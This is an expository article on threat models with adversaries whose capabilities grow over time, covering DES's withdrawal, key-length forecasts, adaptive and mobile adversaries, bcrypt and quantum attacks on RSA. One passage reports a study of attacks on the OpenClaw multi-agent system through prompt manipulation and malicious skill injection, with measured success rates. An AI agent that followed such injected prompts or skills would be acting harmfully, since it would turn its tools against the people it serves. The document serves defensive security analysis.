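# Adversaries whose capabilities grow over time

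## What a threat model fixes, and what changes when attackers improve

In cryptography and computer security, an adversary is the attacker that a system's designers have in mind. A threat model is their description of what that adversary wants, knows and can do. Most threat models give the adversary the same powers for as long as the system runs. But real attackers buy faster machines, learn attacks that nobody knew when the system went into service, and break into more computers. A growing adversary is one that keeps all its earlier powers and at some point gains more. The idea matters wherever protection has to last, as in encrypted archives, computer networks, protocols that many machines run together, and machine-learning models.

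### The parts of a threat model

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gave the definition of a threat model that Internet engineers adopted for their standards. A threat model describes the capabilities that designers assume an attacker can use against a resource. It should cover the attacker's information, control of the system and computing capability. Adding the attacker's goal gives four parts: goal, knowledge, access and resources.

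One attacker of a hospital's patient database may want to read a record, another to alter it, and another to lock the staff out. These goals match the three in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), which are compromising privacy, violating integrity and breaking availability. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the database and ways of attacking it. In machine learning, NIST distinguishes a white-box attacker, who knows a model's training data and architecture, from a black-box attacker, who may be able to query the model but otherwise knows little or nothing about it. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Access is what the attacker can reach, such as the hospital's network traffic, a nurse's account or a backup disk. Resources are computing power, money and time.

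A threat model also deliberately excludes some attackers. Rescorla and Korver point out that almost any system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources, so designers have to declare some threats out of scope. HelseID's *Attacker model*, which guided the choice of a security profile for Norway's health sector, makes the same point about protocols. In the Internet threat model of 2003, the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, delete, alter or forge any packet on it. But the computers at each end are assumed to be uncompromised, because protecting a conversation when one of them is compromised is extraordinarily difficult. Showing that a protocol is secure under this model therefore doesn't show that it protects a hospital whose own PC is infected.

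### A record that must stay secret for thirty years

Suppose that in 1977 a hospital encrypts a psychiatric record that must stay secret until 2007. It uses the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's new standard cipher. According to NIST (2004), the government had judged DES adequate against any practical attack for the fifteen years it was expected to be in use, with a review every five. By July 2004, NIST considered DES vulnerable to massive parallel computing, in which many processors share the work of trying every possible key, and proposed withdrawing the standard. NIST announced the withdrawal on 19 May 2005 in *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46–3* (2005), when the record still had to stay secret for two more years.

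The record's ciphertext, key and cipher were the same as in 1977, but attackers had become more capable. The 1977 judgement was not wrong, since it covered only fifteen years. The hospital's error was to rely on it for a secret that had to last thirty. The hospital would not have noticed when the protection failed. That happened before the cipher was withdrawn, because the attack was already feasible when NIST proposed the withdrawal.

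A hospital that encrypts a record in 2026 and must keep it secret until 2056 faces the same problem. It would typically encrypt the record with a symmetric cipher, which uses one key to encrypt and decrypt, and send that key to another clinic under a public-key algorithm such as RSA. A large quantum computer could break RSA, and NIST's proposed timetable, presented by Regenscheid (2026), would deprecate RSA and other vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Approved symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security would remain approved. The record's own encryption may therefore last until 2056, but the algorithm protecting its key would be disallowed 21 years earlier, and anyone who breaks RSA can get the key and then the record. The dates are policy proposals from a November 2024 draft, not forecasts of when anyone will have such a computer.

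### Exposure periods and capability sets

The time during which a successful attack would still do harm is the exposure period. For the hospital it is thirty years. In NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft guideline for US agencies, the corresponding term is the "security life" of the data, and the draft sets it against the "algorithm security lifetime", the estimated period for which an algorithm will keep data safe. If the hospital encrypts at time t₀, the exposure period has length L and the algorithm's lifetime ends at T, then the rule is

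t₀ + L ≤ T.

In NIST's example, an algorithm's lifetime ends on 31 December 2050, so nobody should use it after 31 December 2040 to protect data that must stay secret for ten years. For data that must stay secret for thirty years, the last day to use it would have been 31 December 2020. NIST's proposed end date for RSA is 2035. By the same calculation, hospitals should have stopped using RSA for thirty-year secrets at the end of 2005, nineteen years before NIST proposed that date.

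That last result is a little unfair, since nobody could have applied the rule in 2005 with a date from 2024, but it shows where the rule is weak. T is an estimate, and NIST warns that it can change when researchers find new weaknesses, attackers' processing power jumps unexpectedly, or another assumption behind it fails. L is uncertain too, and the draft notes that data has often stayed sensitive well beyond what its owners first expected.

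A more general notation helps with attackers whose improvement does not come down to a single date. Let C(t), the capability set, be everything the adversary is able to do at time t. A static adversary has the same C(t) throughout. For a growing adversary,

C(s) ⊆ C(t) whenever s is earlier than t,

and at some time the set becomes strictly larger. (Growth is a separate matter from adaptivity, where the adversary chooses its moves in the light of what it has seen, and from mobility, where it moves between machines but holds only a limited number at once.)

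Let B(D) be the set of attacks that would defeat a defence D. The defence holds at time t if C(t) and B(D) have no member in common. Against a static adversary, a designer can check this once, on the first day. Against a growing adversary, a defence that fails at time s also fails at every later time, because the successful attack stays in C(t). So D protects the record through the whole exposure period exactly when it holds at the end, at t₀ + L. The designer in 2026 has to reason about C(2056) without being able to test D against an attacker from 2056.

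This reasoning assumes that the owner cannot change D later. A fixed defence is a protection that nobody can change once the protected thing has been released or copied. An updatable defence is one that its owner can replace or strengthen after deployment. With an updatable defence D(t), C(t) and B(D(t)) must share no member at any moment t, so the owner has to stay ahead of current attackers but can prepare for those of 2056 later. NIST gives agencies that buy systems the same choice between selecting algorithms that should stay secure for the system's entire life and making sure that the algorithms are easy to update.

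Updating often takes a lot of work and money. To replace an algorithm, a hospital has to find out which of its systems and software libraries use it, and it may need new hardware. It also has to coordinate the change with every clinic and laboratory it exchanges data with.

The same record can have both a fixed defence and one that can be updated. The hospital can re-encrypt the file on its own server in 2034 if RSA looks insecure. It cannot re-encrypt a copy that an eavesdropper recorded in 2026, and NIST advises owners to assume that outsiders may have kept such copies to decrypt later. Whether a defence is fixed therefore depends on who holds the copy, not on the choice of cipher.

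### Comparing attackers

One attacker dominates another if it is at least as strong in every respect. The stronger attacker can always imitate the weaker one by leaving its extra powers unused, so it can exploit every flaw the weaker one can. A defence that stops the stronger attacker therefore also stops the weaker one.

In many pairs of attackers, neither can do everything the other can. Rescorla and Korver describe a password sniffer, who only needs to read packets on a network, and Morris's sequence number guessing attack, which requires writing packets but not reading them. An attacker who can only read and one who can only write can each do something the other cannot. The attacker in the Internet threat model, who controls the whole channel, can do everything either of them can.

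*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, a system in which several AI agents, programs driven by language models, can run commands and use tools on their host computer. The paper describes an attacker by five numbers between 0 and 1: network access, ability to manipulate the agents' prompts, ability to plant malicious extensions ("skills"), privileges on the host machine, and ability to obtain credentials. Attacker 1 is no stronger than attacker 2 if none of its numbers is higher than attacker 2's. In these terms, a growing adversary is one whose numbers may rise or stay the same but never fall.

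They also define a single score, a weighted sum of the five numbers, so that they can plot risk against attacker strength. The score ranks every pair, but the weights do much of the ranking. Here are two attackers with invented values, an outsider who sends crafted messages over the Internet and a clerk with high privileges on one machine:

| | Outsider | Clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network access | 0.9 | 0.2 |
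| Prompt manipulation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Skill injection | 0 | 0 |
| Local privilege | 0 | 0.9 |
| Credential acquisition | 0 | 0 |
| Score with all weights 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Score with 0.6 on local privilege, 0.1 on the rest | 0.17 | 0.56 |

Neither attacker dominates the other, and a change of weights can reverse their order. Such pairs are typical when there are many dimensions. If all ten numbers are drawn independently at random, one attacker dominates the other only one time in sixteen.

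In the OpenClaw experiments, the single score accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in a measure of failures at the system's internal trust boundaries. But its correlation with the extra authority that attacks gained was only 0.235 over nine data points, which is indistinguishable from chance. This does not fit well with the researchers' conclusion that authority grows faster than attacker capability.

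Another of their results shows that a system can become less safe even when the attacker doesn't improve. With one agent running, attacks succeeded in 24 per cent of trials. With seven agents, and a rule that OpenClaw acts if any one of them proposes an action, they succeeded in 86 per cent. Seven independent chances at 24 per cent each give 1 − 0.76⁷, or about 85 per cent, so the rule alone explains the rise. In the notation above, B(D) grew and C(t) did not. To measure the effect of improving attackers, researchers have to hold the system constant, or they can't tell which of the two caused a change in the success rate.

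*Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020) uses a coarser scheme, with two axes, for people who try to get into a phone. The first axis is capability: that of an average user, a developer who knows the phone's internal structure, or a manufacturer who may also hold the cryptographic keys. The second is effort, meaning the resources of an individual, an organisation or a nation state. The resulting grid has nine cells, which form 36 pairs. In nine of those pairs, each attacker is stronger than the other on one axis, so neither ranks higher overall. An example is a manufacturer's engineer who acts alone and a state that knows no more than an ordinary user. The industrial security standard ISO/IEC 62443 instead uses a single scale of four levels, from protection against casual violation to protection against sophisticated means backed by resources.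 This scale can rank every attacker, but only by combining skill and resources into one measure.

### Computing power, knowledge and access

An attacker's goal can stay the same for decades while the other three parts of the threat model grow. Those parts correspond to the three items in Rescorla and Korver's definition.

Growth in computing power ended DES. Trying every key was an obvious attack in 1977 and required only enough processors to finish the search.

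Attackers can defeat a defence by learning more, without any extra computing power. Many cases in machine learning involve adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model gets them wrong. Defensive distillation was proposed as a protection, but Carlini and Wagner then devised a better method of searching for small alterations, and it worked against distilled models. NIST describes a history of this in the field, in which researchers publish a defence after testing it against a fairly weak adversary and others break it with a more powerful attack. NIST explains that many of these defences have worked in practice but have not been proven secure, so a new discovery can undo them.

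An attacker's access grows when it gains control of more machines, accounts or parts of a network. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, Arkko and Farrell (2020) cite a 2011 attack that affected 4.5 million DSL modems in Brazil. A captured home router can attack other devices in the house, which an outsider may have had no way to reach before. Arkko and Farrell argue that the 2003 model, which assumes the computers at each end are uncompromised, no longer suffices on its own, partly because better encryption of traffic has led attackers to target devices and suppliers instead. Some of this shift adds nothing to C(t), because it comes from attackers who could already have broken into PCs in 2003, but the modem attack is a clearer case of growth.

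The growth condition fits knowledge best, because nobody can make attackers forget a published attack. Computing power also tends to accumulate, although an attacker can run out of money to pay for it. The condition fits access worst, because a hospital removes a capability from C(t) when it resets a stolen password or cleans an infected PC. A designer who assumes growth anyway will overestimate an attacker who has lost capabilities, and will probably spend more on protection than the record needs.

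## How a growing adversary differs from a static, an adaptive and a mobile one

Cryptographers, network researchers and machine-learning researchers all contrast a static adversary with a more flexible one. In some models the flexible adversary reacts to what it sees, and in others it moves between machines. Only a few models let the adversary gain powers it lacked at the start.

### Static and adaptive adversaries

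In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute something from their private data without revealing the data to one another. Five hospitals might work out a joint survival rate this way. An adversary corrupts some of the parties, learning what they know and controlling what they do. *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes adversaries by how they choose which parties to corrupt. A static adversary, which the paper calls non-adaptive, chooses them before the computation starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses them during the computation, using what it has learned so far. Each may corrupt at most t of the n parties in total, and a corrupt party stays corrupt to the end.

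In one example, a dealer splits a secret among √t randomly chosen parties, where t is the number of parties the adversary may corrupt. All √t parties are needed to rebuild the secret, and the dealer publishes their names. Suppose there are 300 parties and the adversary may corrupt any 100 of them, but not the dealer, so that ten parties hold the secret. An adaptive adversary reads the list, corrupts those ten and learns the secret. A static adversary has to choose its 100 parties before the list is published, and the chance that they include all ten holders is about 1 in 81,000.

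According to Cohen and Shochat, cryptographers widely accept that the difference disappears for perfectly secure protocols, which give the adversary no chance of success. The dealer's protocol is not a counterexample, because it gives the static adversary a very small chance of success.

Online learning makes a similar distinction. A program picks one of n experts each day, and the adversary assigns each expert's advice a loss from 0 to 1. In *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023), an oblivious adversary chooses all the losses in advance, while an adaptive one sets each day's losses that morning and can take the program's earlier picks into account. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as an example of the oblivious setting and competition with other traders on the stock market as an example of the adaptive one.

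An adversary can do a lot of damage just by reacting. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies programs that observe only the loss from the option they took. It measures policy regret, the gap between what a program lost and what it would have lost with the best alternative policy, such as taking the same option every day. This comparison accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to the alternative policy. If the adversary has unlimited memory, no such program can guarantee that its average daily policy regret shrinks towards zero.

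Suppose an adaptive adversary secretly marks one of two options as bad. If the program chooses that option on the first day, the adversary gives it a loss of 1 on every later day, whatever it does. Otherwise, the adversary never gives it a loss. The program has a one-half chance of starting with the bad option, so its expected loss is about 0.5 a day indefinitely, whereas always choosing the other option would have led to no loss. An adversary that remembers only a limited number of days can't keep punishing the program for its first choice, and Arora and colleagues found a general way to keep regret low in that case. With either adversary, the possible loss each day stays between 0 and 1 and does not grow over time.

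*Technical Privacy Metrics*, a survey by Wagner and Eckhoff (2018), extends the distinction from victims to strategy. Its static adversaries choose their strategy and resources before an attack and keep to them, while its adaptive ones change strategy during the attack, for instance after learning the system's parameters by observation. The survey classifies the amount of resources separately. Machine-learning researchers also call an attack "adaptive" when an evaluator designs it against a particular defence after studying how that defence works, so much of the adapting happens before the attack starts.

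### Mobile and growing adversaries

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, introduced an adversary that moves through a network like a virus. At the start of each round, it places t pebbles on any t machines, using everything it has learned from the machines it has controlled. It controls a machine for as long as a pebble stays there. When it removes the pebble, the machine reboots with clean software and fresh random numbers. The adversary can therefore corrupt every machine eventually, but never more than t in one round. It can also leave its pebbles in place, so Ostrovsky and Yung call their model strictly stronger than one with t permanently corrupted machines.

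*Distributed CONGEST Algorithms against Mobile Adversaries* (Fischer and Parter, 2023) uses "static" in a different sense, for a setting in which the same machines or connections stay corrupt throughout. The opposite of "static" here is "mobile", not "adaptive".

A formal definition of a growing adversary comes from a doctoral thesis on digital archives, Geihs (2018), in *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality*. At each time t there is a class Mₜ of computing machines available, and

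Mₜ ⊆ Mₜ′ whenever t is earlier than t′.

The machine class M₁ might contain only ordinary computers, while M₂ might also contain quantum computers. The adversary is a sequence of programs, one for each time, and each runs on a machine from the class available at that time. At the next time, the current program stops and its successor inherits the contents of its memory. A function ρ(t) limits the total number of steps that all the programs may have taken by time t. Because the program can change as well as the machine, the model also covers newly discovered algorithms. The same condition applies to the capability set C(t), which covers everything the adversary can do, including what its access to machines and accounts allows.

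### Choosing moves and gaining them

Adaptivity concerns how an adversary chooses among its moves, and growth concerns which moves it has. An adversary can have either property without the other, as with these four attackers on a hospital network:

| | Same limit every year | Limit rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan made in advance | Attacks ten computers from a list | Attacks ten listed computers this year and thirty next year |
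| Choices made along the way | Attacks up to ten computers, choosing each after seeing what the last one held | Does the same with up to ten this year and up to thirty next year |

A mobile adversary has the same number of pebbles in every round, so it need not be growing either.

C(t) has to contain whole strategies, including those that begin by corrupting more machines. If it covered only what the adversary can do with the machines it currently holds, every adaptive adversary would be a growing one, because an adversary that holds sixty machines can read data that it couldn't read when it held ten. For an adversary limited to a hundred machines, the strategy "corrupt up to a hundred machines, one after another, and read their data" is available on the first day. Taking the sixtieth machine is part of that strategy, and the adversary grows only if its limit rises above a hundred.

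### Four hard cases

Suppose an attacker has $10,000 and rents computers at a dollar an hour. It can run ten for a thousand hours or a thousand for ten hours. Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary-Augmented Simulation to evaluate fairness on HyperLedger Fabric*, give their adversary a budget of this kind, and it can take an action only if the remaining budget covers the action's cost. Garay, Johnson and colleagues, in *Resource-based Corruptions and the Combinatorics of Hidden Diversity*, similarly assume that some parties take more resources to corrupt than others. With a fixed budget, renting more computers isn't growth, and it leaves the attacker with less to spend later. The attacker grows if it earns more money, or if the price falls to fifty cents and the same money buys twice the computing.

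Other models limit the attacker's speed instead. In *Modeling Computational Security in Long-Lived Systems*, Canetti, Cheung and colleagues allow each task to occur at most rate × d + burst times in any interval of length d. An attacker who goes from renting ten machines to renting a thousand may exceed that limit even if the total bill is the same. So whether renting more machines counts as growth depends on what the threat model limits.

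Suppose a criminal group has kept an attack secret since 2024 and first uses it in 2027. The group's capabilities haven't grown, because the attack was already in C(2024), but the hospital's list of attacks to defend against has. If researchers then reconstruct the attack and publish it, other attackers can copy it, and their capabilities do grow. Publication adds nothing to the capabilities of an adversary that stands for all real attackers together, but it may add a great deal to those of an ordinary thief. A rising count of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that the best attackers have improved.

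An attacker who learns a defence by probing it is harder to classify. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) considers a classifier that gets 2 per cent of ordinary images wrong, and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake, which takes fifty tries on average, and then resubmits that image for the rest of the run. The classifier's error rate over the whole run is about 99.5 per cent. To keep it to 5 per cent, the classifier would need an error rate on ordinary images of roughly 1 in 10,000.

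This attacker knows more at the end than at the start, but it follows one strategy throughout, and the designer could calculate the result beforehand. It is adaptive within a limit of 10,000 queries, and it would be a growing adversary if that limit rose. Goodfellow describes a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance, where an intruder who keeps trying different patterned glasses is likely to be arrested. If the same system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy and test glasses at home.

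The objection to this answer is that studying the cipher for thirty years and using whatever the attacker finds is also a strategy, and they could have started it on the first day.

The definitions don't rule this out, and on that reading all growth in knowledge would be adaptivity. In practice, though, a designer can work out what fifty queries will yield but can't list the results of thirty years of research, so it is more useful to count such discoveries as growth.

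In the last case, an attacker loses a machine but keeps the data copied from it. When the hospital cleans an infected server, the growth condition fails because the attacker can no longer read new records there, even though it keeps the records it has already copied. If it also copied the server's private signing key, it can keep sending messages in the server's name for as long as other machines accept that key.

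*Fully Fluctuating Sleepy Consensus from Minimal Assumptions* (Nieto, Efron and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawback of this for consensus protocols, which let many machines agree on a common result. When the adversary obtains signing keys, earlier protocols needed the active honest machines to outnumber all the machines the adversary had ever corrupted. If an attacker holds five of a hundred machines and moves to five new ones each week, it has held fifty after ten weeks, and the requirement fails even though it controls only five at any time.

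This attacker behaves like a growing adversary against a defence that relies on secret keys, but not against one that relies only on who controls the server today. For a particular defence D, the difference depends on whether the attacker can ever lose an attack that would defeat D, that is, whether C(t) ∩ B(D) ever loses a member.

### Whether a designer can leave time out

There is a good argument that none of this requires a model of time. A defence that stops a strong attacker also stops every weaker one, and a growing adversary is strongest at the end. So the designer can check the defence against a static adversary with the final attacker's powers and ignore the years in between.

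The argument is correct for a fixed defence with a known endpoint, because such a defence holds throughout the exposure period if it holds at the end. An example is a record that an eavesdropper copied in 2026 and that must stay secret until 2056. The static adversary has to start with the copy and everything else the real attacker will have collected by 2056. The proof does not need to model time, but the designer must still forecast what attackers will be able to do in 2056 to choose the right adversary.

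An archive that must stay secure indefinitely has no strongest attacker to design against. Suppose attackers try every possible key and double their speed every two years. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so it adds two years of protection. A key can therefore be made long enough to last until any given date, but not forever. Canetti and colleagues considered choosing a very large security parameter, the number that sets how hard a scheme is to break, but rejected this because it demands protection against an overly powerful adversary in the short run and gives no useful information about the long run. Assuming an adversary with unlimited computing power was no better, since such an adversary would immediately break every scheme that relies on hard computations.

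Their own model limits how much work the adversary can do per unit of time. It also requires the chance of a new successful attack to stay small in each limited period, whatever happened earlier. They acknowledge that the limit on speed never rises, so their adversary can run for a long time but its capabilities don't grow.

Protection against the final attacker may also be impossible or impractical. Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann (2016), in *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection*, point out that digital signatures can hardly, if at all, withstand unlimited computing power. Anyone can check a signature with the signer's public key, so an attacker with enough computing power can try signing keys until one works. A designer who insisted on stopping that attacker would have to do without digital signatures.

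An archive can rely on signatures for longer than any one signature scheme stays secure, because it can add new signatures made with stronger schemes. For example, a time-stamping authority signs a record and the date in 2026. In 2034, before that scheme becomes insecure, an authority with a stronger scheme signs the record, the old timestamp and the new date. The archive repeats this before each later scheme becomes insecure. In 2056 a verifier checks that each signature was still secure when the next one was added, and that the latest is secure now. An attacker may by then be able to forge the 2026 signature, but the verifier would also require the later timestamps, and the attacker can't forge the latest one. Geihs and colleagues proved the method secure, provided that the authorities sign the correct time and the archive replaces each scheme before it fails.

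A static adversary with the powers of 2056 would defeat this archive. It could forge a timestamp from 2026 while people still trusted the old scheme, and then have the later authorities sign the forgery. The archive therefore fails the static analysis even though it is secure against the growing adversary. Testing each signature scheme against the attacker of the year in which the archive retires it works better, but this requires a series of dated attackers, which is a model of growth. Secrecy can't be renewed in the same way because, as Geihs notes, there is usually no way to make an attacker forget what has leaked.

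Sometimes the exposure period ends before the strong attacker arrives. A hospital's network may run until 2056, but a login code on it may expire after thirty seconds, so someone who works out the code from recorded traffic decades later gains nothing. The designer should therefore consider the attacker's capabilities up to the date when each secret stops mattering, not the date when the system closes. Modelling the attacker as a static adversary with the powers of 2056 would assume that it could get the code before the code expired, and the designer would add protection that nobody needs.

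### Limited access that adds up

A mobile adversary may look weaker than it is. Suppose twelve clinics each hold one share of a key, and any seven shares can be used to rebuild it. The adversary controls two clinics at a time and moves to two new ones each month. By the fourth month it has eight shares and can rebuild the key, although it has never controlled more than two clinics at once. A designer who tested the system only against a static adversary controlling two clinics would have judged it secure.

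The designer could instead assume a static adversary that holds every clinic the real adversary has visited. After six months, that would be all twelve clinics, and no way of splitting the key would protect it. This assumption is too pessimistic, because clinics that replace their shares every month and erase the old ones can keep the key safe. The eight shares the real adversary collects in four months are then useless to it, because at most two come from the same month.

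The clinics must erase the old shares. Ostrovsky and Yung state that protection against a mobile adversary is impossible if machines can't erase parts of their memory. Erasure is difficult to guarantee in practice. Canetti and colleagues give the examples of operating systems that free memory without erasing it, or that take periodic snapshots in case of errors. An adversary that first enters a clinic in March may then find January's share in a backup.

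## Attackers whose computing power grows

An attacker who only gets faster is the easiest kind to plan for, because a designer can convert the growth into key bits: each doubling of the attacker's speed cancels one bit. If the work that an attacker can afford doubles every d years, a key that must last T years needs

T/d

more bits than a key that is just long enough today. An attacker who can try 2⁷⁰ keys a year now, and doubles that every eighteen months, will be trying 2⁹⁰ a year in thirty years, after twenty doublings.

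Searching during all the years in between would add very little for that attacker. If speed doubles every d years, the total work equals d/ln 2 years of work at the final speed, which is 2.2 years here. The whole thirty-year search therefore covers about 2⁹¹ keys, and half of that work is done in the last eighteen months.

The choice of d matters much more. Thirty years of protection takes 30 extra bits if speed doubles every year, but only 10 if it doubles every three years.

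### From chip prices to key lengths

In late 1995, US export policy generally limited mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, hired seven cryptographers and computer scientists to estimate the key length businesses needed. According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), their report apparently came out of a one-day meeting in Chicago.

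*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) bases its estimates on the price of chips. A custom chip costing $10 could test 200 million keys a second. An intelligence agency that spent $300 million on such chips could find a 56-bit DES key in 12 seconds, and a company that spent $10 million could do it in six minutes. A 75-bit key has 19 more bits, which multiplies those times by about 524,000, to about 70 days for the agency and six years for the company. Each 75-bit key would cost the agency $19 million to find. The group considered 75 bits enough for 1996.

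To cover the next twenty years, they assumed that the computing power available for a given cost would keep doubling every eighteen months. At that rate, twenty years of growth requires 13.3 extra bits of key. They rounded this up to 14, which brings the key length to 89 bits, and recommended 90. The twenty years had to cover both the working life of the equipment and the life of the secrets, since a cipher keeps encrypting new secrets until it is retired.

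The 1996 estimate erred on the safe side by overstating attackers' computing power. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and needed four and a half days on average. According to the 1996 figures, custom chips worth $300,000 should have taken three hours. The machine's average time was 36 times that long, a difference of only about five bits of key length, or eight years of growth in computing power.

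Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, took a different starting point. The US government had planned to review DES every five years, so they assumed that breaking it took enough work to protect commercial data until 1982. An early version of *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* put that work at two months on 7,000 personal computers of the late 1990s. Slides for *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* give two rates of growth: the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, and attackers' budgets double every ten years. Together these add 1/1.5 + 1/10, or about 0.77, bits a year. (Users who never trusted DES that far can replace 1982 with an earlier year, which lengthens all their keys.)

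Extending both rules gives these minimum lengths, rounded up to whole bits:

| Year of the attack | Blaze and colleagues | Lenstra and Verheul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 75 | 67 |
| 2016 | 89 | 83 |
| 2026 | 95 | 90 |
| 2056 | 115 | 113 |

The 1996 group's rule starts eight bits higher because the group wanted protection from intelligence agencies, while Lenstra and Verheul began with ordinary commercial security. Lenstra and Verheul's rule grows faster, and both reach 128 bits in about 2075.

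US federal guidance now uses a few fixed security levels instead of a continuous curve. The 2020 edition of NIST's key-management guideline accepts 112 bits of security for new data until the end of 2030 and requires at least 128 from 2031. By either rule, a 128-bit key is long enough for the psychiatric record that has to stay secret until 2056. It's doubtful that computers will keep doubling in speed for that long, but a designer loses little by assuming they will. As Blaze and colleagues point out, encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than with a 40-bit one.

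All these figures assume that the attacker has to try keys one by one, which is their weak point. Blaze and colleagues made this assumption throughout, but warned that cryptographers would call it rash. They wrote that many cryptographers would recommend keys at least twice as long as brute force alone requires. The extra length guards against the discovery of faster attacks, which can't be predicted from how quickly computing power doubles.

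### Passwords, where the secret can't get longer

People can't add a bit of entropy to their passwords every eighteen months to keep up with attackers' growing computing power. They choose passwords they can remember, and an attacker who tries the most likely ones first will find many of them. The defender can still make each guess require more computation.

A server normally stores a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. At login, it hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies the file of hashes can test guesses the same way, so the speed of the attack depends on how long each hash takes to compute. The traditional Unix function did a fixed amount of work, so each new generation of computers could test guesses faster.

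*A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme* (Provos and Mazières, 1999) proposed bcrypt, a function that requires an adjustable amount of work. The administrator chooses a number c, and bcrypt repeats its slow setup step 2ᶜ times, so raising c by one doubles the work per guess. Each stored hash records the value of c that produced it, so one file can hold both old and new hashes.

Suppose a hospital clerk's password is among the billion (2³⁰) likeliest. At a cost setting of 10, a thief needs up to 2⁴⁰ repetitions of the setup step to find it. If the thief's hardware doubles in speed every eighteen months, it will be sixteen times as fast after six years, and the hospital can restore the original search time by raising the cost to 14. Logins would then take sixteen times as long on the old server, but no longer than before on a new server that had improved at the same rate. If attackers' hardware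 improves faster than the hospital's, the hospital can't preserve the search time without slowing logins. Graphics cards, for example, can test many guesses at once, which doesn't help a server check a single login.

The hospital can't convert its stored hashes directly, because it doesn't know the passwords. It has to wait until the clerk next logs in and then hash the password again at the higher cost. An account that nobody uses stays at cost 10. The hospital also can't upgrade the hashes in a copy stolen before the change, so bcrypt is a fixed defence for that copy, even though it is updatable for the hospital's own file.

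### A puzzle that opened fifteen years early

Searches for keys and passwords divide easily among many machines, so an attacker with twice the money finishes in half the time. In 1999 Ronald Rivest, who co-wrote the 1996 key-length report, published a puzzle that is hard to divide this way. He called it LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and meant it to take about 35 years to solve.

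To solve Rivest's puzzle, one starts with the number 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, each time dividing the result by a certain 616-digit number and keeping only the remainder. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Rivest could use a shortcut to work out the answer himself because he knew the two prime factors of the 616-digit number.

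He had to forecast the speed of a single computer rather than anyone's budget. Using the chip industry's projections, he allowed for about six doublings in speed by 2034 and assumed that the solver would move to a faster machine every year. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, announced the solution in April 2019, after about three and a half years of computation on one core of an ordinary desktop processor, or roughly 700,000 squarings a second. Another group, Cryptophage, was then close to finishing a run of about two months on a programmable chip.

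Nobody had found a way to avoid the squarings. Rivest's explanation was that hardware and software had sped up each one by much more than he had predicted. Unlike someone choosing a key, he had no easy way to guard against that. A hospital can add forty bits to a key as a precaution and hardly notice the extra computation, but a puzzle that has to open in about 2034 can fail by opening late as well as early. A longer chain of squarings makes it less likely to open early but more likely to open late.

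### A machine that would do different work

A quantum computer would give attackers new methods as well as more speed. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for such a machine to factor large numbers, and RSA is secure only while nobody can do that. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits would make the attack only about eight times as long. Three doublings of the attacker's speed would cancel that gain, which would take four and a half years at the rate used above, so longer keys are not a practical answer.

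Quantum computers would weaken symmetric ciphers much less. The best general quantum search, Grover's algorithm, needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to find a 128-bit key, and the steps are hard to divide among machines. Doubling the key length cancels the whole gain.

An attacker would need a large quantum computer to break RSA-2048, mainly because qubits make errors so often that many physical ones must be combined into each reliable one. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA integer in 8 hours, assuming one error per thousand operations and a million rounds of error correction a second. Under the same assumptions, Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate to fewer than one million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He saved qubits mainly by doing the arithmetic more compactly and storing idle qubits more densely.

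In February 2026, Webster, Berent and colleagues put the requirement below 100,000 qubits in *The Pinnacle Architecture*. This figure is not quite comparable with the other two, because its design uses error-correcting codes that need links between distant qubits. The earlier designs connect each qubit only to its neighbours, which is easier to build.

All three estimates are for machines that nobody has built. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. But the gap has been closing from both sides, because hardware has improved while the estimated size of the machine an attacker needs has shrunk by a factor of 200 in seven years. A designer who followed only hardware progress would have missed that reduction. Three estimates under differing assumptions are too few to calculate a doubling time, and I doubt one would help much here. The cost of breaking DES fell year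 by year, so its users could watch it fall, but a quantum computer slightly too small for RSA-2048 can't break it, however much the attacker spends on running it.

### Proofs about a sequence of machines

Designers of long-lived archives have to allow for both kinds of growth at once. Geihs's thesis does this by modelling the adversary as a sequence of programs, each running on a machine from the class Mₜ available at its time. *ELSA* (Geihs and Buchmann, 2018), which presents a design for an archive of medical or government records, takes this model from *Long-Term Secure Commitments via Extractable-Binding Commitments* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017).

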